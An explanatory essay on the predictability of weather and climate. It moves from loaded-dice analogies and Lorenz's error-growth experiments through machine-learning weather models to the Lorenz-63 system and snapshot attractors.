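# Why climate can be forecast when weather cannot: loaded dice, chaos and the prediction of distributions

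## Weather, climate and the loaded die

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at one place and time. Climate is the statistics of the weather over a long period, including its average, its spread and how often extremes occur. Meteorologists can forecast next Tuesday's weather in some detail but can say almost nothing about a given day next year, yet climate scientists forecast how temperatures will have shifted by the 2050s or the 2090s. The usual explanation compares the atmosphere to a loaded die. Nobody can predict the next roll, but anyone who knows how the die is loaded can predict how often each face will come up.

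The length of a "long period" is partly a convention. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, allows anything from months to millions of years in its glossary, *Annex VII* (2021), and gives 30 years as the classical choice. Whatever the period, climate scientists try to forecast a distribution, which is a list of the possible outcomes with the probability of each. The distribution of a town's average July temperature might put most of the probability between 18 and 22 °C and a little on 25 °C. Its standard deviation (σ) measures how widely the outcomes spread around their average. Scientists usually report temperatures as anomalies, which are differences from the average of a stated base period. If a town's Julys averaged 20 °C over the base period, a July of 21.5 °C has an anomaly of +1.5 °C.

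Weather is hard to forecast far ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. It follows exact physical rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow until they produce very different weather. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Climate Change Paradox* (2025), Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, encountered this in 1961 while rerunning a computer simulation of an atmosphere, and he later concluded that weather forecasts would never be worth much beyond two weeks. A Penn State course page, *Weather Forecasts End, But Climate Forecasts Continue*, describes a thermometer in Fargo, North Dakota, that reads 87.1 °F at noon when the true value could as easily be 87.102 or 87.009. Forecasts run from each value with a good model agree for a few days, then drift apart, until one has a cold front on a day when the other has none. Every run still produces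 a North Dakota summer, and climate forecasts try to use that regularity.

The climate varies because of forcings and internal variability. A forcing is an outside influence, such as added greenhouse gas or volcanic haze, that changes the Earth's energy budget, and scientists measure it in watts per square metre. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere and cooled the Earth by about 0.5 °C for up to a year, according to the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020). Internal variability is the variation that the climate system produces by itself, with no change in forcing. The best-known example is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and disturbs weather far away.

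To separate the two, modellers run an ensemble, which is either many runs of one model from slightly different starting states or runs of several different models. Nobody knows how much carbon dioxide people will emit, so most long-range climate forecasts are projections, which hold only if emissions or forcing follow a stated path. Giorgi (2005) notes that the field has often avoided the word "prediction" because non-experts easily misread it.

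### The objection, and the IPCC's answer in 2001

People often ask climate scientists how they can forecast the climate 50 years from now when they can't forecast next month's weather. In *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007), the IPCC compared the problem to predicting lifespans. Nobody can predict the age at which a particular man will die, but statisticians know that men in industrialised countries live to about 75 on average, and they can be very sure of that figure.

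A harder version of the objection is that the climate itself, including the oceans and ice, is chaotic, so averaging over the weather doesn't solve the problem. Christopher Monckton, a British critic of mainstream climate science, has argued that accurate long-term climate prediction is therefore impossible "by any method". Skeptical Science's *Chaos theory and global warming* quotes this claim in order to rebut it. In a passage reproduced by The Real News, Monckton says the IPCC agreed in its 2001 report that the climate can't be predicted over the long term.

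The 2001 report does contain that concession. In its final chapter, *Advancing Our Understanding*, Moore, Gates and colleagues call the climate system a coupled, non-linear, chaotic system and conclude that "the long-term prediction of future climate states is not possible". Monckton's passage leaves out what comes next, which is that the target must be "the prediction of the probability distribution of the system's future possible states". Modellers estimate this distribution by generating ensembles. In a longer version of the statement, in the section *Balancing the need for finer scales and the need for ensembles*, the chapter calls this prediction the most that anyone can expect to achieve. Modellers then identify climate change by finding significant differences between the statistics of such ensembles.

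This is a larger concession than the life-insurance reply. In the simple picture, weather is random and climate, being an average, is steady. In the 2001 picture, the average of any particular future decade is also partly a matter of chance, and what can be predicted, if anything, is the range of possible decades and the probability of each. Lorenz had drawn a similar distinction between a "first kind" of prediction, which follows the sequence of states from the present one, and a "second kind", which describes how the statistics differ when outside conditions differ.

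The loaded die illustrates why a climate forecast should target the distribution, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict that distribution. Annan and Connolley (2005), in *Chaos and Climate*, argued that, on the evidence, chaos matters much less for climate prediction than for weather forecasting. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, accused the climatologist Judith Curry of conflating the two tasks in a report for a British group, the GWPF. The accusation is fair against anyone who infers that the statistics are unpredictable just because the exact state is. It is also wrong to infer that statistics must be predictable because they are statistics, and the die is useful mainly because it makes clear that their predictability has to be shown separately.

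### The die in numbers

The atmospheric scientist Andrew Dessler gave the analogy in its standard form in *Climate models vs weather models* (2006), on the blog Science Politics Climate Change. Forecasting the weather, he wrote, is like predicting the next roll of a six-sided die, and forecasting the climate is like predicting the average and standard deviation of the next 1,000 rolls. The dice analogy wasn't new. James Hansen had painted a die blue, white and red in 1988 to stand for cold, average and warm summers, according to NASA's *The New Climate Dice* (2012). Within days of Dessler's post, Inkstain's *Climate Forecasts vs. Weather Forecasts* called it "the old dice metaphor".

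A fair die averages 3.5, with a σ of 1.71. The best single guess for the next roll is 3.5, although no roll can equal it, and the typical error of that guess is 1.71. The average of *n* rolls typically differs from 3.5 by about σ/√*n*, the standard error. For 1,000 rolls that is 1.71/31.6, or about 0.05. Someone who can't predict the next roll can therefore still be confident that the average of the next thousand will fall between 3.4 and 3.6. The σ of those thousand rolls is also predictable, to within about 0.02.

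Robert Grumbine, in More Grumbine Science's *Climate Change Detection* (2008), suggested loading the die by taping a 6 over the 1. The faces become 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6. The average rises by 0.83 to 4.33, and σ falls to 1.49. The rise is only about half of the fair die's σ, but the chance of a six doubles from one in six to one in three, and a 1 can no longer happen.

A player might notice the loading after 13 rolls, when the shift of 0.83 in the average is twice the loaded die's standard error of 0.41, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. A sceptic who starts by assuming the die is fair should use the fair die's σ, which raises the number to 17 rolls. Even that is optimistic, because when the true shift equals the threshold, chance will leave the observed shift below it about half the time. It takes roughly 60 rolls for the usual ranges of the two dice, two standard errors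 either side of each average, to stop overlapping.

Stefan Rahmstorf (2014), in *The most common fallacy in discussing extreme weather events*, describes a stranger in a pub who rolls a suspect die 12 times, gets two sixes and declares it normal. A fair die gives exactly two sixes in 12 rolls 30% of the time, and a die loaded to throw twice as many sixes does so 13% of the time. Someone who initially thought the die equally likely to be fair or loaded should now be about 70% confident that it is fair, so the result is only weak evidence. With 120 rolls, the expected counts are 20 sixes for the fair die and 40 for the loaded one, each give or take four or five, which makes the two easy to tell apart.

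A loaded die is harder to detect when it is thrown with fair ones. Grumbine's version uses five dice and records their total, which averages 17.5 when all are fair and 18.33 when one is loaded. The shift is the same 0.83 as before, but the four fair dice add their own scatter, so it takes about 80 throws instead of 13 for the shift to reach twice the standard error. Much of the difficulty of finding climate change in a local record arises in the same way, because unrelated variation can hide a real shift.

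Grumbine ends by asking whether the climate changed when the tape went on the die or when the statistics showed it. If climate is a distribution, it changed when the tape went on, and the player didn't notice for another 80 throws because there was too little data to show the change.

### What has to be true of the climate

The die makes long-range forecasting look easy because dice have several properties that the Earth may or may not share. Researchers test each one with a different body of evidence.

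- The next roll has to be unknowable. If forecasters could see a particular July ten years off, nobody would need odds. Forecast experiments show how far ahead the weather can in fact be seen.
- Stable odds have to exist. A cube has them by virtue of its shape. Science of Doom's *Natural Variability and Chaos* (2014) points out that a chaotic system has well-defined long-run statistics only if it is "transitive", roughly, if it ends up with the same statistics wherever it starts. Whether the climate is like that is a question for theory and simple models.
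- Someone has to be able to work out the new odds before the rolling starts. With the taped die this takes a minute. The IPCC's FAQ offers a climatic case: at the end of spring one can safely predict that the coming summer in Melbourne will very likely be warmer on average, because the sun will be higher, although the daily weather is unpredictable beyond a week or so. But Melbourne has had a great many summers to learn from. For an atmosphere with twice the carbon dioxide, scientists have to get the odds from physics, and the best check is to compare old predictions with what happened.
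- There have to be enough rolls to see the odds. If one roll is one summer in one town, Dessler's 1,000 rolls take a thousand years. Temperature records from many places, and repeated simulations, are two ways of getting more.
- The faces have to be known. Nobody working out the odds for a die allows for a 9. The IPCC's 2001 report did allow for something of the kind: its section *Predictability in a Chaotic System* warns of thresholds and of "surprises" that are by their nature hard to predict. Studies of extreme events and arguments about model error bear on this one.

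### Two ways in which climate is unlike dice

Successive years, unlike rolls of a die, are not independent, because the upper ocean holds heat and carries part of one year's anomaly into the next. A climate record is therefore less informative than its length suggests. If half of each year's anomaly carries over, the standard formula multiplies the number of years by (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) to get the equivalent number of independent years, so 30 years of data determine the average about as precisely as 10 independent years would. This carryover also makes some prediction possible. El Niño develops in a partly predictable way, and weather services use it to issue seasonal forecasts that do better than simple guesses, though the IPCC adds that these forecasts have no skill in some places.

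In the same post, Dessler warned against concluding that climate modelling is easier than weather forecasting. Climate models, he wrote, must also simulate oceans, ice and living things, which a weather model can treat as fixed for a fortnight, and must rely on uncertain estimates of future emissions. He added that a forecast for the next few years has to get the size and timing of El Niño right, but one for a much longer span does not.

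The other difference is that the loading keeps changing. Grumbine tapes over one face and leaves the die alone, whereas greenhouse gas concentrations rise every year and volcanoes erupt unpredictably. A closer analogy would be a die that someone files down a little before every roll. The odds would then differ from roll to roll, and no run of rolls, however long, would reveal the odds on any one of them. Daron and Stainforth (2013) make the same point in terms of dynamics. If outside conditions were fixed, scientists could define climate by the attractor, the set of states that the system settles into and then wanders among. Because conditions change, that definition does not apply directly to the real world, and scientists can quantify it only in a model.

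A 30-year average is therefore a blend of 30 slightly different dice. An ensemble avoids this by rolling many copies of the same die at the same moment, so the distribution for 2050 comes from the spread across the runs in that year, with no averaging over time. This can't be done with the real Earth, which has only one history. The number of runs needed depends on the question. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 estimated that it may take hundreds of runs to determine changes in the odds of rare local extremes, but far fewer for changes in the odds of a warmer-than-average hemisphere. In *Insights from Earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects*, Deser, Lehner and colleagues find that internal variability limits the accuracy of projections for regions and single decades, and that no improvement can remove those limits.

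Running more simulations with one model also does not correct errors in the model. Pooling different models helps somewhat, but the IPCC noted in the same chapter that modelling groups did not develop them independently. Agreement among twenty models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among twenty independent ones.

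## Forecast experiments: how far ahead the weather can be predicted

The loaded-die argument depends on the next roll being unpredictable. Meteorologists test this for the atmosphere with twin experiments. They run a weather model twice from almost identical starting states and measure how far apart the two runs are on each later day. The small difference at the start represents the errors in real measurements. Eventually the runs differ as much as two weather maps picked at random from the same season. At that point the error has "saturated", and the forecast is no better than a guess.

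### How an error grows

Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, used existing forecasts to compare runs of one model from slightly different states. Every day the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) forecast each of the next ten days, so for any Friday it had one forecast from Wednesday and another from Thursday. Lorenz compared such pairs over 100 days in the winter of 1980–81. He used the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, about half its value at the surface, because maps of that height show the large weather systems.

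The differences levelled off at about 110 metres. Lorenz described their growth with the equation d*E*/d*t* = *aE* − *bE*², where *E* is the error, *a* sets how fast a small error grows, and the second term slows the growth as the error gets large. The best fit had small errors doubling every 2.4 days. It follows from the equation that the ratio *E*/(110 − *E*) doubles every 2.4 days however large the error is, which makes the growth easy to work out by hand. A starting error of 10 m gives a ratio of 10/100, or 0.1, and the error then grows like this:

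| Day | Plain doubling (m) | Lorenz's equation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.4 | 20 | 18 |
| 4.8 | 40 | 31 |
| 7.2 | 80 | 49 |
| 9.6 | 160 | 68 |
| 12 | 320 | 84 |
| 14.4 | 640 | 95 |

By day 12 the error is about three-quarters of what a random guess would give. Halving the starting error to 5 m delays the error growth by about two and a half days, and halving it again adds about the same delay. If this pattern continued, there would be no ultimate limit to forecasting, because enough halvings would extend forecasts by a month or a year.

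### Where the two-week limit comes from

The two-week figure began as an extrapolation of this kind. In the 1960s a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, used an early global model to test how errors grow. Jule Charney and colleagues reviewed the results from this and two other models in 1966 and settled on five days as the time an error takes to double. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes their conclusion that the limit was "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer". If a forecast's initial error is an eighth as large as the error of a guess, it needs three doublings, or 15 days, to match it.

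Errors grew faster in later models. They doubled in three days in Smagorinsky's more detailed model of 1969. Lorenz (1975) put the usual range of doubling times at two to four days, and Lorenz (1982) gave 1.85 days for the northern winter alone. A forecast limit calculated only from a doubling time also moves further ahead whenever the observations improve.

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed a fixed limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Large weather systems contain thunderstorms, which contain gusts, which contain eddies, and the smaller the motion, the faster its errors double. Errors also spread from small motions to larger ones. Durran and Weyn (2016) retrace his calculation for an error confined to motions 38 m across. Within 20 minutes, the error ruins the forecast of all motions up to 1 km across, and it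 then keeps spreading to larger ones.

Suppose an error takes eight days to spread through the largest scales, four days through the scales below them, then two, then one, and so on. The total never exceeds 16 days, however small the scale at which the error starts. Each further halving of the starting error therefore extends the forecast by less. Lorenz concluded that such a system, though it follows exact rules, is "observationally indistinguishable" from one that is partly random.

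Lorenz proposed this horizon for a simplified model. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further than the 1969 abstract, saying in Penn State's *Predictability limit* that Lorenz "proved" the horizon exists. The main objection, given in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that Lorenz combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a distribution of energy across scales that doesn't fit them. Better evidence came from global models fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. In *Insights into atmospheric predictability through global convection-permitting model simulations*, Judt (2018) ran twin simulations on a 4-km grid. Errors grew through storms for the first two days, then more slowly with the large midlatitude weather systems until about day 13. He put the limit at two to three weeks.

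### Why better observations buy less and less

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, measured current forecast skill and the skill forecasters could hope to reach. They ran 20-day forecasts with ECMWF's 9-km model from six start dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, with ten runs in each set. In one version, the starting states differed by as much as the uncertainty that present-day measurements leave. In the other, they differed by a tenth as much, which is probably a smaller uncertainty than any observing network will achieve.

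Forecasters usually judge skill by the anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast pattern of departures from normal with the observed one. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast is usually considered useful if it scores at least 0.6. The score fell to 0.6 at about day 10 with present-day errors, and between days 13 and 15 with errors ten times smaller. The runs came to differ from each other as much as randomly chosen weather states do after 10–12 days with present-day errors and 14–15 days with the smaller ones.

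In one of their cases, a cold surge hit northern Europe in early January 2016, and ECMWF's 15-day forecast missed it. A second run, from a starting state altered by a tenth of the usual uncertainty, predicted slightly mild weather over northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were normal or slightly above normal.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the error growth with d*ε*/d*t* = (*aε* + *b*)(1 − *ε*), where *ε* is the error in wind energy as a share of its saturated value. The new term, *b*, represents the error that small-scale processes such as storms continually add. While errors are small, the solution behaves as though the starting error were *ε*₀ + *b*/*a* instead of *ε*₀. Better instruments can reduce *ε*₀ but not *b*/*a*.

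Reducing the error in a forecast's starting conditions brings diminishing returns. Cutting today's error by about 20% would add roughly one day to the forecast, cutting it by half would add two, and cutting it by 90% would add three to five. Eliminating almost all of the remaining error would add perhaps hours or minutes. The limit also depends on the size of the motion. Motions less than 200 km across become unpredictable within three days, and those under 1,000 km within ten.

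The experiment covers only two short periods and treats the model as a perfect copy of the atmosphere. A single pair of runs with a 3-km American model gives the result some support, since errors grew similarly over ten days, but Zhang and colleagues note that finer models may show faster error growth and so a shorter limit. Lorenz saw room for progress in 1982, when he wrote that ten-day forecasts might eventually match the seven-day forecasts of the time. The useful range did grow from about seven days to about ten over the three decades before 2019.

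### A month of skill, with hindsight

The most serious recent challenge to the two-week limit comes from AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, rather than solving physical equations. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) changed only the starting states given to Google DeepMind's GraphCast.

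They started a two-day forecast from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and compared it with the ERA5 data for those two days. They then calculated how a small change in each starting number would alter the error, adjusted all the numbers to reduce it, and repeated this up to 100 times. They lengthened the forecast three days at a time, repeating the procedure at each length. They ran forecasts of up to 14 days from 732 start times in 2020, and of up to 32 days from 61 of those.

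The average error at day 10 fell by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. In the longer set, the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5 and remained statistically distinguishable from that of the unadjusted forecasts until day 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in measuring the atmosphere. So GraphCast seems able to follow the real weather for about a month from at least one of the starting states that the observations allow.

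Finding that state requires the following month's weather, so this isn't a forecast. It is like working out, after a die has landed, exactly how someone would have had to throw it. Vonich and Hakim offer no way to find the state in advance. Adding the average of all 732 adjustments to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the gain comes from adjustments specific to each date.

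Their own twin experiment suggests how hard it would be to find a starting state that gives a good forecast for a month. The difference between two GraphCast runs from nearly identical states doubles about once a day. Thirty doublings multiply an error by about a billion, so the starting state would have to be right to something like one part in a billion in the directions in which errors grow, and no weather station comes close to that. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which carries about seven digits, was too coarse for them beyond 14 days.

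Vonich and Hakim also suggest that small-scale errors in the real atmosphere may affect the large scales only weakly. GraphCast works on a grid of about 110 km and contains no individual thunderstorms. If storms quickly upset the large-scale flow, a model without them should lose track of the real weather within a couple of weeks whatever its starting conditions, but GraphCast doesn't. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that forecasts of middle-sized weather may often fail because of errors that are large-scale from the start. Their finding applies to today's forecasts and doesn't settle how far ahead the weather could ultimately be predicted.

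The bolder conclusion is weakened by the fact that a starting state chosen with hindsight can also cancel the model's own faults. If GraphCast tends to move storms too slowly, the tuning can start them slightly further east. Vonich and Hakim tested for this by feeding the adjusted states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. At day 4, where Pangu-Weather gained most, its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather can accept only some of the adjusted numbers. The rest suggests that much of the improvement came from correcting GraphCast's faults rather than from better knowledge of the atmosphere. Before this test was published, *30-day forecast?* (Voosen, 2025), a news story in *Science*, had reported that experts were urging caution.

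In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (November 2026) tried to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model, using 36 start times from 2017. Making small changes to GraphCast's internal weights, with the starting state left alone, cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost the same as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. A close match to the real weather therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

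They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, and put other useful changes into GraphCast's weights. Under that rule, the adjusted starting states alone cut GraphCast's error in the 500-millibar height by 31%, compared with 79% before, while Pangu-Weather's gain rose from 14% to 21%. Some of the improvement is real, since two differently built models both benefit, but it is much smaller than the original 79%. Flaws that the two models share could also account for some of it. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that a month of tracking is evidence of a longer limit, because they can't separate real correction from overfitting (tailoring the adjustments to one particular stretch of weather).

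### AI models without the butterfly effect

GraphCast's twin runs also differed from those of physics-based models. In a physics-based model, a smaller starting error grows faster, because it is at first confined to small, quick motions. Specialists call this the butterfly effect, and it is why Lorenz's 1969 limit is finite. In AI models, tiny errors grow at the same rate as larger ones. The models are still chaotic, but each halving of the starting error adds the same extra forecast time, as in the table above, so better observations would keep extending their forecasts with no final limit.

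Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data. AI weather models learn from data that leave out small, fast motions and usually come in steps of 6 to 24 hours. The models can therefore learn the average effect of storms on the larger flow without the errors that come with simulating each storm.

The cleanest test used Lorenz's toy system, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks of identical design on different portions of its output. The network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and had no butterfly effect. In the network trained on the full output, errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the true system, and its forecasts were about seven times worse.

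They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version was skilful to 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed something like a butterfly effect but was skilful to only 2.0 days. This second test is weaker because the 1-hour version takes 24 steps to cover a day, which gives its own errors far more chances to build up. Its fastest early error growth also wasn't necessarily where the rain was, whereas in physics-based models it is. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not call it the real butterfly effect.

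Their oddest result supports the same explanation. They trained a network to predict the weather backwards in time, and it was skilful 6.5 days into the past, while the matching forward network was skilful 9.1 days into the future. A physics-based model can't do this because friction and mixing smooth out small differences, so running them in reverse amplifies every small error until the calculation fails. Since the network could predict backwards, it must have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

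Newer AI models that produce an ensemble of forecasts don't clearly fix the problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four of them from a single start date in June 2021. In all four, errors spread to larger scales, but the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales well. The failure is clearest in NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning. Its ensemble spread at scales of about 400 km began more than ten times too small and stayed too small. The other three began with realistic spread at that scale, which left little room for growth, so the test is less informative about them.

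Twin runs of today's AI models therefore can't measure Lorenz's limit, because the models lack the process that would set it. The models' accuracy may mean that small scales affect large ones less than physics-based models imply, or just that leaving out the small scales is a good way to forecast the large ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

### Single days and long averages

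Which estimate is right hardly matters to the difference between weather and climate forecasts, because none of them would let anyone forecast the weather on a particular July day ten years from now by measuring today's atmosphere more carefully. Even with Charney's old doubling time of five days, which is slower than almost every later estimate, and ignoring the butterfly effect, an error would double 730 times in ten years and be multiplied by a number with 220 digits. An outlying estimate that Physics World reports puts the limit at about 129 days, which is still well short of a year.

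Twin experiments can't show whether anyone can forecast the average of many such Julys. They measure only the difference between two runs, so they leave out whatever the runs have in common. For example, both of the runs that disagreed about Europe in January 2016 had a northern winter, but the experiment doesn't measure that agreement. The twins also share the same greenhouse gases and the same sun, and Zhang and colleagues followed theirs for only 20 days. To find out how the odds respond to a change in forcing, researchers need to compare the statistics of runs with different forcing.

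Lorenz expected averages to be predictable further ahead than the weather on single days. He advised in 1982 that forecasters looking more than a month ahead should mostly attempt weekly, monthly and longer averages and other statistics. Some AI forecasting models now do something similar. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather. It matched ECMWF's physics-based ensemble overall and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

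Those forecasts still start from the present state, so they are predictions of Lorenz's first kind. Predictions of the second kind depend on whether the weather's statistics hold steady, and the twin experiments give only a hint that they do. The errors in Lorenz's experiments levelled off near 110 m because the model's winter weather had a stable spread, but 100 days of one winter can't show whether that spread, or the average around which the weather varies, would stay the same for a century.

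## Theory and simple models: why a chaotic system can have predictable statistics

Theorists study whether a chaotic system keeps the same average and spread over centuries, and how both change when outside conditions do. In his Stockholm conference paper *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) laid out what a climate forecaster would have to establish.

### Two kinds of prediction, and a warning

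A forecast that the next century will be colder than this one is a prediction of Lorenz's first kind. An estimate of how much warmer the climate would be with twice the carbon dioxide is a prediction of the second kind, and it has no date unless somebody also predicts when the carbon dioxide will double. Lorenz thought that people worried about the next century want the first kind, because the climate will change over a century whether or not carbon dioxide does. They might have to settle for the second because forecasters lack the skill to make the first.

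Predictions of the first kind have no single time limit. Annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. These limits depend on how slowly large errors grow to their maximum size, so the doubling time of small errors is little help in finding them. Slowly changing parts of the system, such as sea surface temperature, can keep errors below that maximum for a long time. Ice sheets change even more slowly, so a forecast that no ice age will have begun a century from now is almost certain to be right.

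Predictions of the second kind are simplest if the system is transitive, meaning that it has the same long-run statistics wherever it starts. An intransitive system has two or more sets of long-run statistics and may keep one of them forever. An almost intransitive system keeps one set for a very long time and then switches to another, like a player who swaps one loaded die for another every few thousand rolls. Lorenz mentions a conjecture that ice ages and the warm periods between them are two such sets. Nobody knew in 1975 which type the Earth is, and an observer living through one long spell of an almost intransitive climate would find it hard to tell.

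He then concluded that the easier a climate is to predict in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second. If nine-tenths of each year's anomaly carries over to the next year instead of half, next year is much easier to predict, because this year's anomaly accounts for 81% of the variance in next year's. But 30 years of data are then equivalent to only 1.6 independent years instead of 10, and getting the equivalent of 10 takes 190 years of data. A simulation meant to measure the effect of doubled carbon dioxide should therefore run for longer than the climate stays predictable from its starting state. The large models of the time ran at most about a hundred times faster than real time, so simulating 190 years would have taken nearly two years of computing.

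### Lorenz's three equations

In 1963 Lorenz had published a system small enough for anyone to experiment on. It describes a layer of fluid between a warm plate below and a cooler plate above, reduced to three numbers. *X* is how fast, and in which direction, the fluid turns over. *Y* is the temperature difference between the rising and the sinking fluid. *Z* measures how far the overturning has distorted the temperature profile between the plates, and it goes up with the flow of heat. Daron and Stainforth (2015), in *On quantifying the climate of the nonautonomous Lorenz-63 model*, give the equations as

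- d*X*/d*t* = *σ*(*Y* − *X*)
- d*Y*/d*t* = *X*(*ρ* − *Z*) − *Y*
- d*Z*/d*t* = *XY* − *βZ*

with *σ* = 10, *ρ* = 28 and *β* = 8/3. (This *σ* is a property of the fluid and has nothing to do with standard deviation.) The parameter *ρ* represents the temperature difference between the plates, so raising it is this system's equivalent of a forcing.

A computer simulates the system by calculating the three rates of change, using them to update *X*, *Y* and *Z* over a small time step, and repeating. Daron and Stainforth start one run at *X* = 1, *Y* = 1, *Z* = 25. The rates are 10 × (1 − 1) = 0 for *X*, 1 × (28 − 25) − 1 = 2 for *Y*, and 1 × 1 − (8/3) × 25 = −65.7 for *Z*. After a step of 0.001 time units, *X* is still 1, *Y* is 1.002 and *Z* is 24.934. The rates are now 0.02, 2.06 and −65.5, so the next step moves *X* to 1.00002. Daron and Stainforth use a more accurate stepping rule, but it works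 on the same principle and involves no randomness.

The equations also show why the system never settles. While *Z* is below 28, the term *X*(*ρ* − *Z*) makes *Y* grow with *X*, and *X* follows *Y*. Their product then drives *Z* up. Once *Z* passes 28, the same term changes sign and pushes *Y* back toward zero. *X* follows, *Z* falls, and the cycle starts again, about once per time unit. Sometimes *Y* passes through zero, *X* follows, and the fluid begins to turn the other way. A plot of the run therefore has two lobes, one for each direction, like the wings of a butterfly. Each lobe surrounds a balance point, (8.49, 8.49, 27) or (−8.49, −8.49, 27), where all three rates are zero. With *ρ* above 24.74, these points are unstable, so any slight displacement from them grows.

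In *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability*, Brayshaw (2018) uses the system to show how two forecasts diverge. An observer measures *X* as 4 and *Z* as 30, each give or take 1, and can't measure *Y*. Some of the runs that fit these measurements cross to the left lobe and others stay in the right one, so an uncertainty of 1 grows to about 30. On average, a small gap between two runs grows by a factor of about 2.5 per time unit. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately therefore extends the forecast by only about two and a half time units.

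Daron and Stainforth then looked at how often each value of *Z* occurs. Over the first time unit of a single run, the histogram is lopsided. Over 10,000 units it is fairly smooth, with a high peak near 18 and a lower one near 34. They also started 100,000 runs from points along a line through the same region and recorded the value of *Z* in each one 1,000 units later. That histogram is nearly the same as the one from the long run, so the share of time a single run spends at each value is close to the odds of finding that value across many runs at one moment.

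The ensemble matched the standard histogram to within sampling error after about 50 time units. The single run took about 400, because a single run can stay in one lobe for a while. Four more ensembles of 10,000 runs, each started from its own small region, showed no trace of that region after 30 to 40 units. As far as computation can show, the system with *ρ* = 28 is transitive, meaning that its long-run statistics do not depend on where it starts. The probability distribution of its state after 100 time units can be predicted, even though the state itself cannot.

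With a smaller *ρ* the same equations are intransitive. At *ρ* = 10 the balance points are stable, and a run settles permanently at *X* = 4.9 or *X* = −4.9, depending on where it began. The chaotic version has the same long-term statistics wherever a run begins, so in this system chaos helps climate prediction, contrary to critics who treat it as an obstacle.

### Changing the odds

In their 2005 post, Annan and Connolley raised *ρ* from 26 to 28 halfway through a run. In close-up, the path looked much the same before and after, but the average of *Z* and its 95% range both shifted. The shift was close to proportional to the change in *ρ*, since raising *ρ* only to 27 gave half of it and raising *ρ* to 30 doubled it. Daron and Stainforth's figures show a similar pattern. Between *ρ* = 25 and *ρ* = 31, the average of *Z* rises from 20.5 to 26.4, or about one unit of *Z* for each unit of *ρ*.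 The highest value rises from 41.0 to 50.9 and the lowest only from 2.5 to 3.4, so raising *ρ* moves the top of the distribution much further than the middle.

In 1993 Tim Palmer, a physicist then at ECMWF, left *ρ* unchanged and added a constant push to the equations for *X* and *Y*. According to Strommen's *On the response of Euro-Atlantic regimes to forcing and the Palmer Hypothesis*, the two lobes stayed where they were, but the system spent more time in the lobe towards which the push pointed. Brayshaw plots the system with a constant of 0 and with a constant of 10, and the frequency distribution shifts between the two. The push matters most when a run passes between the lobes, where a small nudge determines which one it enters.

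The closest parallel in the theory to a loaded die is a climate in which the types of weather stay the same and only their frequencies change. Suppose a region's winter alternates between mild spells averaging 5 °C and cold spells averaging −1 °C. If each takes up half the time, the winter averages 2 °C. If the mild spells' share rises to 60%, the winter averages 2.6 °C, even though neither kind of spell is any warmer.

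Palmer proposed that forcing acts in this way on winter weather over the North Atlantic and Europe, which tends to fall into a few recurring patterns, or regimes. According to Strommen, the idea works very well for forecasts weeks to months ahead, and forecasters use it routinely. It has been harder to test on global warming, because the usual methods find patterns that themselves change over the decades. Dorrington, Fabiano and Strommen (2022) separated out the variation that comes from the speed of the jet stream, and found three patterns that remained stable through the twentieth century and in projections of severe warming. The share of time spent in each pattern hardly changed, but how long each lasted at a time changed dramatically. Strommen counts this as support for Palmer, provided that the hypothesis includes persistence. That version is looser than Palmer's original claim, which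 was about the share of time spent in each regime.

### When the forcing keeps changing

The histograms so far describe systems under constant external conditions. For a changing climate, theorists replace the attractor with a snapshot attractor, which mathematicians call a pullback attractor. Suppose a great many histories start in the distant past from many different states and undergo the same sequence of forcing. Once the effect of their starting states has faded, the states they occupy at a given instant form the snapshot attractor for that instant. The share of histories in each part of the attractor gives the probability that the climate is in that part.

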